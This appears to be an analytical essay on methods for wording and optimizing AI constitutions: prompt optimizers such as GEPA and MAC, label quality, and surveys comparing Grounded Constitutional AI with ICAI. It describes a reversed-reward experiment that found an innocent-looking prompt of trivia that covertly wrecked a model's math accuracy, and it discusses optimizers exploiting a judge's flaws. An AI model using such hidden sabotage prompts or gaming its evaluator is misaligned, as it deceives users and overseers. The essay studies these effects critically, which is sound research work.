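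Harmlessness may differ from temperature in a way that better measures can't fix. Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so when two thermometers disagreed, at least one was wrong. Harmlessness may instead be what Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call a "Ballung" concept. *Measurement in Science* describes these concepts, such as poverty, as having fuzzy boundaries and too many sides to fit on one scale without losing some of their meaning. If the chemist favors one wording and the crowdworkers favor the other, even after both have checked for mistakes, "harmless" may cover two aims, such as preventing injuries and avoiding offense. The developer would then do better to write a separate principle for each aim than to keep looking for the best wording of a single principle.

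## Multi-Agent Constitution Learning: choosing by automated optimization

Training a separate model on each candidate wording is so expensive that a developer can try only a few. A prompt optimizer avoids this expense by changing only the text given to an already trained model. It repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score better. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to write whole constitutions. Its method, Multi-Agent Constitution Learning, can test far more wordings than a person would, but it needs an answer key to score them. The accuracy of that key matters more as the search improves.

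### How a prompt optimizer works

The developer gives the program a starting instruction, some examples and a metric. A language model proposes a new version of the instruction, and the program uses the metric to score it on the examples. If the score rises, the program keeps the new version and builds on it. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong et al., 2024) introduced an optimizer called MIPRO. It has a language model write candidate instructions and collects worked examples from runs that scored well. It then tries combinations of the two on small random batches of the training data, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination. It periodically tests the leading combinations on all the training data.

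One of their experiments began as an accidental comparison of equivalent wordings. They had asked Llama-3-8B to classify irises, but spelled one species "versicolour" instead of "versicolor". Before any optimization, accuracy was 32.0% with the first spelling and 40.9% with the second. No competent reader would see two different instructions there. (If the grading program accepted only the dataset's own spelling, some of the gap came from the grading.)

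*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimizing model more information than a score. The model reads a record of what the system did on a few examples, along with feedback such as an error message, and revises the instruction to fix what went wrong. If the revision does better on those same examples, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set. GEPA builds on any version that is best on at least one validation example, because a search that always builds on the version with the highest average tends to get stuck. It returns the version with the highest validation average.

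Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average test score from 53.0 to 65.2. Instructions that GEPA had optimized for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so much of the gain carried over from one model to the other. But an instruction can score well on the validation examples and still do poorly on the test. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates returned an instruction for Qwen3 8B that scored 28.2 on a test of instruction-following, where the starting instruction had scored 36.9. The starting instruction was also a candidate, so the selected instruction must have at least matched it on the validation examples.

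These gains probably come mostly from adding content. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly rephrase an instruction without changing its meaning. This produced no significant improvement on science, logic or arithmetic problems. Asking the model to improve the instruction helped on two of the three problem sets. Picking the best of several rephrasings in each round made no significant difference either, though with only five runs per set the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Optimizers, like ICAI+, mostly change what an instruction asks for, so their successes are weak evidence of how much choosing between equivalent wordings helps.

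### Four agents and an answer key

Thareja and colleagues think that existing optimizers produce sprawling prompts that are hard to audit. MAC therefore leaves the main prompt alone and changes only a numbered list of rules. They tested it mainly on finding private information in documents. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, divide the work:

- The annotator applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents and lists the phrases it considers private.
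- The decision agent looks at which private phrases the annotator missed and which harmless ones it marked, then chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
- The creator writes a new rule if the decision is to add one.
- The editor revises an existing rule if the decision is to edit one.

The annotator then rereads the same eight documents under the changed constitution. If the score rises, MAC accepts the change. If it doesn't, MAC asks for another proposal, up to a fixed number of times, and otherwise keeps the old rules. It also tests the constitution periodically on validation documents and returns the version that did best there. In symbols, MAC looks for the constitution *C* that maximizes

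*μ*(*A*(*D*; *C*), *Y**)

where *D* is the set of validation documents, *A*(*D*; *C*) is the annotator's list of private phrases, *Y** is the correct list, and *μ* is the metric that compares them.

The metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked phrases that are correct) with recall (the share of correct phrases that the program marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

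Suppose a document has ten private phrases, and the annotator marks eight phrases, six of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is about 67%. A marked phrase is correct only if it matches the answer key exactly, so marking "Smith" when the key has "Mr Smith" counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

Exact matching affects the wording of the rules. One healthcare rule tells the annotator to split adjacent phrases when needed, and a legal rule tells it not to mark the "st" or "th" in a date. These instructions help the annotator reproduce the habits of whoever made the answer key, but they don't protect anyone's privacy.

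### Results on three kinds of document

The researchers used documents from three domains: judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, financial conversations with AI assistants, and clinical case reports. In each domain, they used 160 documents for training, 16 for validation and 16 for testing. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives F1 on the test documents. The last column gives MAC's scores with no examples added to the prompt, which the researchers reported twice in a later experiment on adding examples.

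| Documents | Model size | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO | MAC, later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 38.8 and 42.6 |
| Legal | 7B | 55.1 | 52.1 | 38.6 | 54.9 and 56.4 |
| Legal | 14B | 67.3 | 50.1 | 44.3 | 73.4 and 72.2 |
| Finance | 3B | 30.1 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 17.4 and 13.8 |
| Finance | 7B | 37.5 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 and 38.8 |
| Finance | 14B | 45.5 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 48.5 and 48.5 |
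| Healthcare | 3B | 9.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 16.4 and 17.0 |
| Healthcare | 7B | 20.1 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 10.1 and 9.9 |
| Healthcare | 14B | 26.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 16.2 and 16.3 |

MAC wins eight of the nine main comparisons and loses to both rivals on healthcare with the smallest model. Thareja and colleagues suspect that a model that small can't diagnose such complicated errors. But by the later experiment's figures, MAC would roughly tie with GEPA on healthcare at 3B and come last at 7B and 14B. Thareja and colleagues don't explain the differences, which may come from separate runs. MAC leads on legal and financial documents by either set of figures, though only slightly on legal documents at 7B.

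The comparison may also have favored MAC. Thareja and colleagues allowed each method 480 passes, which for MAC meant reading 160 training documents three times. That count leaves out MAC's second reading of each batch under the changed rules. If the program follows the published algorithm, MAC needed at least 960 passes, plus more for validation and repeated proposals. GEPA had a cap of 480 in total. In their own experiments, Agrawal and colleagues allowed GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051 passes, most of which it used for validation.

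### What 16 validation documents can distinguish

A validation set of 16 documents provides more than 16 data points, because each document contains many phrases to find. At the average rate, 16 healthcare documents contain about 2,000 such phrases, 16 legal documents about 930 and 16 financial documents about 380. But phrases in the same document aren't independent. For example, a wrong rule about court names may cause a dozen errors in one judgment and none in the next.

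The paper doesn't report how much the difference in F1 between two constitutions varies from document to document, but suppose the standard deviation is ten points. The average difference over 16 documents then has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a lead would have to exceed five points to be statistically significant. Detecting a true one-point advantage with 80% probability would take nearly 800 documents. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 examples for development and up to 2,000 for testing on their larger tasks. With 16 documents, a developer can detect a jump like the one from 50.1 to 67.3, but has little chance of telling which of two good paraphrases is better.

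MAC also has several chances to pick a constitution that scored well by luck. It checks the validation score every five batches, 12 times in all. If 12 equally good constitutions had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The test documents are separate, so this doesn't inflate the reported results, but MAC may return the wrong constitution.

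Luck matters even more in accepting individual changes. The annotator's answers are partly random, so its score can change even when it reads the same eight documents under the same rules. A new rule with no effect would still beat the old score about half the time. With three attempts, at least one such rule would beat the old score about three quarters of the time. A useless rule accepted this way may stay, since MAC removes a rule only if the decision agent selects it for removal and the score then rises.

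### Where the labels for "private" came from

Thareja and colleagues call *Y** the "ground-truth output" and say it reflects a definition "revealed only through labeled examples". MAC therefore tries to infer the definition of "private" from the labels, its only source.

One example of the problem is a healthcare rule it learned that requires the annotator to mark subtypes of heart failure, such as "diastolic heart failure", as private when they appear in a patient's history, but not to mark generic conditions. This is an odd idea of privacy, because most patients would consider a heart failure diagnosis private with or without a subtype, and neither "heart failure" nor "diastolic heart failure" identifies anyone by itself.

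The labels probably had nothing to do with privacy originally. The healthcare documents come from a dataset that Caufield (2019), in *MACCROBAT*, describes as 200 hand-annotated texts, taken from published articles and cut down to the details of clinical cases. The annotation scheme was meant to help programs extract medical information. Its categories include diseases, medications, lab values, body parts and colors, along with a few that could help identify someone, such as age, date and occupation. *Large-scale application of named entity recognition to biomedicine and epidemiology* uses the dataset for this purpose, training a model to recognize clinical terms.

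Thareja and colleagues appear to have treated all or nearly all of these annotations as private. As a result, 54.9% of the characters in the healthcare documents are labeled private, compared with 10.2% in the legal ones. Redacting more than half of an article that is already public makes little sense as a way to protect patients. So the healthcare score of 26.7 measures how well the annotator found medical terms when told to look for private ones.

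This also changes how to read the comparison with Microsoft Presidio, a standard tool for finding personal information, whose best healthcare score was 12.0, less than half of MAC's. Presidio looks for things like names and phone numbers, so it would lose many points for correctly ignoring a lab value. The later experiment also suggests that the word "private" lowered scores. Giving the 14B model five similar labeled documents along with its healthcare rules tripled its score, from 16.3 to 49.6. Examples can show a model what the annotators marked even if the stated reason for marking it is wrong.

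MAC worked correctly by its own criterion, which was to write rules that matched a target named "privacy". If someone reversed every label, so that private phrases were marked public and public ones private, the same process would search for rules that exposed people's names.

Agrawal and colleagues ran a version of this check by reversing GEPA's reward, so that it searched for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while leaving in everything needed to solve the problems. The winning prompt mentions that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. On 30 new problems, it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. Nothing is visibly wrong with the prompt, and few people reading it would guess that it makes the model mostly end its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

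### When there is no answer key

In principle, privacy experts could correct the healthcare labels by marking the documents again. They would disagree about some phrases, but names and phone numbers are clear cases. For a principle such as "Choose the response that is less harmful", the optimizer would need a different source of scores, such as human labels, a benchmark whose parts the developer weights, or another model's ratings. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that if the metric doesn't match the true objective, MAC may learn rules that raise the score without improving performance.

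Optimizers may be less sensitive to bad labels than this warning implies. Melcer and colleagues trained an optimizer on deliberately wrong answers, and the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on the test than prompts learned from the right answers. Even after 100 rounds, the optimizer hadn't learned to reproduce the wrong answers. The researchers think it mostly learned general advice, such as reasoning step by step and answering in the right format, which helps even when the training answers are wrong.

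But many of those errors, such as the random wrong answers in the logic puzzles, had no pattern that a rule could describe. Annotators who favor evasive responses make the same mistake repeatedly, so a short instruction can describe it, just as ICAI's principles could describe reversed labels.

Melcer and colleagues also traced a false but successful instruction to a model's mistaken feedback. The puzzles asked which of three characters were telling the truth, and occasionally the correct answer for one of them was "unknown". A second model, the critic, judged the answers and supplied the feedback. Its feedback on one puzzle wrongly described all three characters as telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The optimizer used that feedback to write an instruction that these puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The instruction raised accuracy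 because the model answering the puzzles had been answering "unknown" far too often.

Here the answer key was correct for every puzzle, and the false wording won because "unknown" was rarely the right answer. Suppose a model given a truthful instruction solves 60% of the puzzles with definite answers and 80% of the indeterminate ones, while the same model given the false instruction solves 75% and none. If 10% of the puzzles are indeterminate, the false instruction scores higher, 67.5% to 62%. If 30% are, it scores lower, 52.5% to 66%. Testing on held-out puzzles in the original proportions would not reveal the problem.

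The optimizer could choose a principle about harm in the same way. "Assume that the user has good intentions" would score well on a test where nearly all the requests are innocent. An exception for the few that aren't would barely raise the score, so the optimizer would be unlikely to add one.

### A constitution that predicts a rater

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, optimize a text against an automated rater. Their "constitution" lists good and bad strategies for editing a prompt to get a certain result, such as a picture that doesn't match its description. It is not a list of principles for an assistant.

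Multi-Agent Constitution Learning first adds, removes or replaces one concept at a time in many prompts, and records whether the rater counts each result as a success. A language model then reads the constitution and predicts the rater's verdicts. The program revises the constitution based on the wrong predictions and keeps the version that predicts the verdicts best. For pictures by the image generator Imagen 4, optimization raised the accuracy of these predictions from 82.1% to 92.1%.

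How much we can learn about the image generator from this depends on the rater. In two of the three tasks, the rater is close to a ground truth because it counts words or solves equations. In the picture task, Google's Gemini judges how well each image matches its prompt. An edit may succeed because Imagen drew the wrong thing or because Gemini misread a correct picture, and the constitution would recommend the edit in both cases. Kalibhat and colleagues say they assume the rater is reliable and that separating its flaws from the model's needs more research. The rater's flaws probably don't explain everything, since the same rater led to different strategies for different image generators.

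On average, the reported rate of successful edits was 1.86 times as high with the constitutions as without any constitution. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing the text. When the task was to make Gemini 2.5 Pro give short answers, the optimized constitution predicted the rater no better than the first draft (94.7% both times), yet the success rate was 74.7% with a constitution and 25.5% without one. Most of that gain probably came from having a written strategy at all.

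### The case for optimizers

An optimizer needs a metric, so the developer has to write one down, whereas a designer who prefers a wording because it "works remarkably well" may never say what that means. Because MAC's criterion is written down, outsiders can examine it, find out where its labels came from, and object to them.

An optimizer can also find faults that no one thought to look for, because it tests each wording on real examples and analyzes the failures. This is most useful when the answer key is good, as it is for software tool calls, whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's values. In a test of tool calling, MAC raised accuracy from 82% to 87.5%, while GEPA reached 86%.

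Like ICAI, MAC produces rules that people can read, an average of nine per constitution. Anyone who reads the heart failure rule can see that something is wrong. Reading has limits, as the prompt about honey and dolphins shows, but it works well for finding rules whose content is wrong.

### What a stronger search finds

Trying more wordings also makes it easier to find one that the metric overrates. Suppose the real quality of the candidates varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the metric adds an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. This is a reasonable picture of paraphrases, which differ little in quality. If both follow a bell curve and the optimizer picks the highest score, the average results are:

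| Wordings tried | Apparent gain | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The longer search finds a better wording, but in both cases four fifths of the apparent gain is error. Testing on fresh examples will reveal errors due to luck, but not those due to a judge's consistent bias toward long or cautious answers.

The longer search can also lead to a worse wording. Suppose one wording in 500 exploits a flaw in the judge, which gives it the highest score even though its labels are worse than those from the starting text. A person who tries ten wordings has a 2% chance of finding such a wording. An optimizer that tries 1,000 using the same judge has an 86% chance, and will choose it if it finds it.

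A developer can check for this by labeling new preference pairs with both the winning text and the starting text and collecting the pairs whose labels differ. People who had no part in the search, and who don't know which text produced which label, can then choose the better response in each of those pairs. If their choices mostly match the starting text's labels, the judge needs fixing before anyone runs the optimizer again.

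## Grounded Constitutional AI: asking people which text they prefer

None of the numerical methods described so far measures what people think of the constitution itself. In *Beyond Preferences*, Henry Bell, Lara Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues asked a sample of Americans whether they preferred a constitution produced by their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), to one produced by ICAI. GCAI generates a constitution from people's own statements, while ICAI uses only preference labels.

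### What a label leaves out

Bell and colleagues argue that labels don't determine principles. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the assistant apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it names the two words it doesn't recognize and asks for more context. The annotator chose the second response, which is longer and more specific, so a program given only the label could easily infer a preference for detail. But the annotator's written reason was tone, because the first response seemed "a little snarky" and asking for English seemed dismissive. Without that reason, a developer would need other pairs to tell whether detail or tone drove the choice, as with the choices about sustainability.

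Stated reasons have their own problems, starting with how they were collected. They come from annotators who worked on the dataset that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes. These annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing one and explaining why, so the rating form may have suggested some of their reasons. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the explanation has "Helpfulness" and "Clarity" as headings.

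People also don't always know why they chose something. Wu recalls an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, one participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the rejected response as if it were the chosen one, and praised it as "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

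But a constitution may not need the true cause of a choice. Someone who picked the rightmost stockings because of their position wouldn't want "choose the item on the right" as a principle. A stated reason is at least one the person was willing to defend, so it is better evidence of what they would want in a constitution than of what caused their choice.

Reasons also don't necessarily help to predict choices. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing a response and another to give only the choice. The model that gave only the choice did better on a benchmark of preference judgments, 90.0 to 88.1. They warn that a larger dataset or more structured reasons might change this result. Bell and colleagues don't report how well either of their constitutions predicts the labels, so the case for using reasons rests mainly on examples like the flurk.

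### From statements to principles

GCAI uses the HelpSteer2 reasons to produce what Bell and colleagues call contextual principles, which come from experience with actual responses. A language model rewrites each reason as a rule that could apply elsewhere. General principles come from survey answers that PRISM participants wrote before they talked to an AI. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report asking 1,500 people to describe the traits an AI should consistently show and inviting them to add behavior they didn't want to see. A model splits each answer into separate principles.

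People's general statements can differ from what they reward in practice. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate how important qualities such as factuality were to them, and later how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of a response. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though the task's design may partly explain this. Bell and colleagues still have a good reason to use both general statements and conversations. Annotators rarely have occasion to object to vile responses if the assistant already avoids them, so a principle against such responses would rarely emerge from conversations.

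Next, the program groups similar candidates, as ICAI does. For the general principles, it uses a clustering method meant to keep different groups of people represented. A language model then summarizes the five principles closest to the center of each cluster in a single principle.

Scoring depends on the source. For a contextual principle, a reader model applies the summary to the HelpSteer2 pairs, and the score is

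correct choices ÷ (relevant pairs + 9)

The 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all ten of its relevant pairs scores 0.53, while one that is right on 600 of 1,000 scores 0.59.

General principles have no labels to predict, so the program ranks their clusters by how close together the members are, as a rough proxy for consensus. This partly rewards similar phrasing, so a cluster of three people who write "be polite" may rank above a cluster of 200 people who ask for honesty in very different words. The final constitution has ten principles, the top five from each source.

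Reversing every preference label would leave the general half of the constitution unchanged. In the contextual half, the candidates that fit the original labels worst would score highest. But the annotators' reasons would still limit the candidates, so the program would have trouble finding a principle in favor of snarky replies.

### What the summarizing model adds

ICAI keeps one wording from each cluster at random, so it can pick an odd one. Summarizing five wordings makes that less likely, but it produces a sentence that no participant wrote. Suppose five annotators' reasons lead to these principles:

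- "Ask for clarification politely"
- "Don't mock a confusing question"
- "Be patient when a request makes no sense"
- "Don't make the user feel stupid for being unclear"
- "Keep a warm tone when asking what someone means"

A model might summarize these five invented wordings as "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner", which is an actual GCAI principle. All five are about unclear requests, but the summary applies to every request. If a novelist asks for blunt criticism of a chapter, the summary favors the gentler response, while the five originals don't apply because the request is clear.

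The summarizing prompt encourages this by telling the model to capture the general concept and leave out contextual details. When Bell and colleagues had the model summarize an entire large cluster, some of the principles became long lists of details, so they had a practical reason for limiting it to five. But a qualification such as "when the request is unclear" is also a detail, so the model may leave it out.

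Language models tend to drop such qualifications without being asked. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Summarizing a scientific finding is a different task from merging five rules, but in both, dropping a condition changes what the text claims or requires.

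Summaries can also favor common views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions at a time, and a judge trained for the task scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought their view was unusual scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Scores for random groups of opinions differed by no more than 0.002. The gaps are small, and the judge's scores matched people's ratings only moderately well. GCAI may underrepresent unusual views more than these summaries did, because unusual wordings far from the center of a cluster never reach the summarizing model.

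GCAI doesn't check the wording of a general principle after the model writes it. It scores the cluster, so two very different summaries of one cluster would rank equally. A contextual summary must at least predict some labels. A developer could check either kind of summary by having a reader model label the same pairs under the summary and under each of the five originals. If the label under the summary often differs from all five others, the summarizing model has added something that isn't in the originals.

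### What 101 people preferred

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $2.50 each for about ten minutes. They randomly assigned 51 to compare the two constitutions, labeled only A and B. These participants chose which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI used by the US population. They also judged which had better moral grounding, which was more coherent, and which a diverse community could more reasonably accept ("consensus").

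| Question | GCAI | ICAI | Neither | GCAI share, ties excluded | GCAI share, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% | 84% |
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% | 78% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% | 50% |
| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% | 49% |

The published percentages exclude ties, which makes the last two results look more decisive than they were. Even so, none of the five results is likely to be due to chance.

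The GCAI text includes principles against bias and against "false or harmful information", while all ten ICAI principles concern things like detail, clarity and structure, and none mentions accuracy, harm or fairness. Participants noticed this difference, most often giving factuality as the reason for their preference. According to Bell and colleagues, everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness preferred GCAI.

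ICAI used only HelpSteer2, which contains no unsafe prompts or responses according to Wang and colleagues, so it had little chance to learn about harm. GCAI also used PRISM, where people mention fairness far more often (11.5% of texts, compared with 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons). The survey therefore tests the effect of the extra data at least as much as the effect of using written reasons. Surveying people about a constitution based on the HelpSteer2 reasons alone would have separated these effects, but Bell and colleagues don't report doing this. They also compared only one constitution from each method, and another run of either might have produced a better or worse list.

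The other 50 participants each rated six individual principles, so each principle received about 15 ratings. GCAI's advantage disappeared in these ratings. On a five-point scale, average personal agreement was 4.57 for ICAI's principles and 4.44 for GCAI's, and ICAI was slightly ahead on all nine questions. Bell and colleagues report a significant difference on only one of the seven evaluation criteria, though their printed margins exclude zero for two, fairness and resistance to distortion.

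Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that constitutions are "more than the sum of their parts". This is plausible, because people have little reason to object to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" by itself. The problem with ICAI's list is what it leaves out, and readers can see that only by looking at the whole list. The ratings were also so high that they left little room for differences. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people who agree with abstract principles such as "be helpful" often have no considered opinion about them.

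It would be unwise to choose a principle by its individual scores, because some labels may have been mixed up. According to scores matched across two of the paper's tables, "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its behavior" got 3.53 for moral grounding, among the lowest, while "Prioritize natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" got 4.64, the highest of all 20. The two tables also assign six of the principles to different constitutions.

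### What the constitutions did to a model

Bell and colleagues used each constitution to train a version of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the GCAI model scored 62.4% and the ICAI model 62.1%. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, they scored 42.3% and 42.7%. Their bias scores were also nearly identical.

The models' answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses were much less alike. The researchers read the answers and tagged their themes:

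| Theme | GCAI model | ICAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the user | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Raising ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

These results don't conflict with the benchmark results, since neither MMLU nor BBQ tests how a model handles a dangerous request. The 26-point gap in harmful suggestions is too large for the choice of 100 prompts to explain. But each constitution had only one training run, and the paper doesn't report whether the researchers knew which model wrote each answer.

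At least one tag is questionable. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the ICAI model described a rumor about a waterproof phone, called it false and advised readers to verify such stories. The researchers tagged this as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. In another case, the two models gave identical answers to a request for a story to ruin an actress's reputation.

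The difference in behavior probably comes largely from the principles. When both responses to a dangerous request comply to some extent, "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" favors the one with more instructions. Survey participants gave the highest overall rating to "Directly answer the user's specific request", which also comes from ICAI's list. It sounds sensible to someone imagining an ordinary question, but it has a very different effect when the user asks for help with fraud.

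### Endorsement as a standard

Asking people about the text respects those who will live with the assistant. It also lets them reject a principle that scores well on a measure like ICAI's for a bad reason, as the "overly lengthy" one did. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, the public voted on statements that the researchers later reworded. Bell and colleagues instead asked about the finished text, and they still regard GCAI's constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

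Several of the survey's criteria come from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out what a system of rules needs in order to count as law. *The Impersonal Rule of Law* (2015) lists his eight requirements. The survey includes three of them (generality, clarity and consistency) under similar names, and has close counterparts to two more (constancy over time and not demanding the impossible). But Fuller also required congruence between the declared rules and what officials do. In Constitutional AI, the closest equivalent to an official is the reader model that applies the text. Participants never saw its labels, so they couldn't judge congruence.

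The criteria of fairness and consensus come from John Rawls. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes his view that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "as free and equal may reasonably be expected to endorse". A majority vote cannot meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that social contract theorists moved from asking what people actually consent to toward asking what they would have reason to accept. The survey's consensus question asks participants to estimate what everyone else would have reason to accept, and about a third of them had no preference between the texts. Participants could also have preferred GCAI's constitution while finding both unacceptable.

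Endorsement is least useful when the wordings are equivalent. If people think two texts ask for the same thing, any preference between them must come from style or framing. It can't reflect the different labels a reader model produces, because people don't know about them. In the invented example about cleaning products, someone might prefer "Choose the more harmless response" because it is shorter, without knowing that it leads the model to choose a refusal over a safety warning.

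### The same principles in two wordings

A cleaner test would keep the principles fixed and change only their wording. Bell and colleagues accidentally came close to having the materials for this test, because one GCAI principle, about informing users of their options, appears in two versions. The paper's list has "to support versatile and beneficial usage", but the survey has "to empower versatile and beneficial usage". The paper doesn't specify which version they used for training.

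A developer could write two complete versions of the GCAI constitution, have readers confirm that each pair of principles requires the same thing, and then ask a new group which text they prefer. If 60% of people with a preference in the wider population favor one version, the developer would need about 190 people with a preference to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is nearly four times the number who compared the constitutions in this survey.

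Meanwhile, a reader model would label the same preference pairs twice under each version. Differences between two runs on the same version would show how much of the difference between versions is just noise. For pairs that the two versions led the model to label differently, the developer would ask people who hadn't read either text which response is better. If enough labels differed to justify the cost, the developer could also train several models on each version and have people compare the models' answers.

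The first group could also see some of these pairs after choosing a text. Someone who preferred "Choose the more harmless response" would learn that this wording leads the model to choose the refusal, and could then keep or change their choice. If many people changed their choice, they had originally based it on a wrong guess about what the model would do.

People might still prefer the text of one version but the behavior that the other produces. The developer could publish the first and train on the second, but that would violate Fuller's requirement of congruence. It would be better to write a third version and test it the same way.
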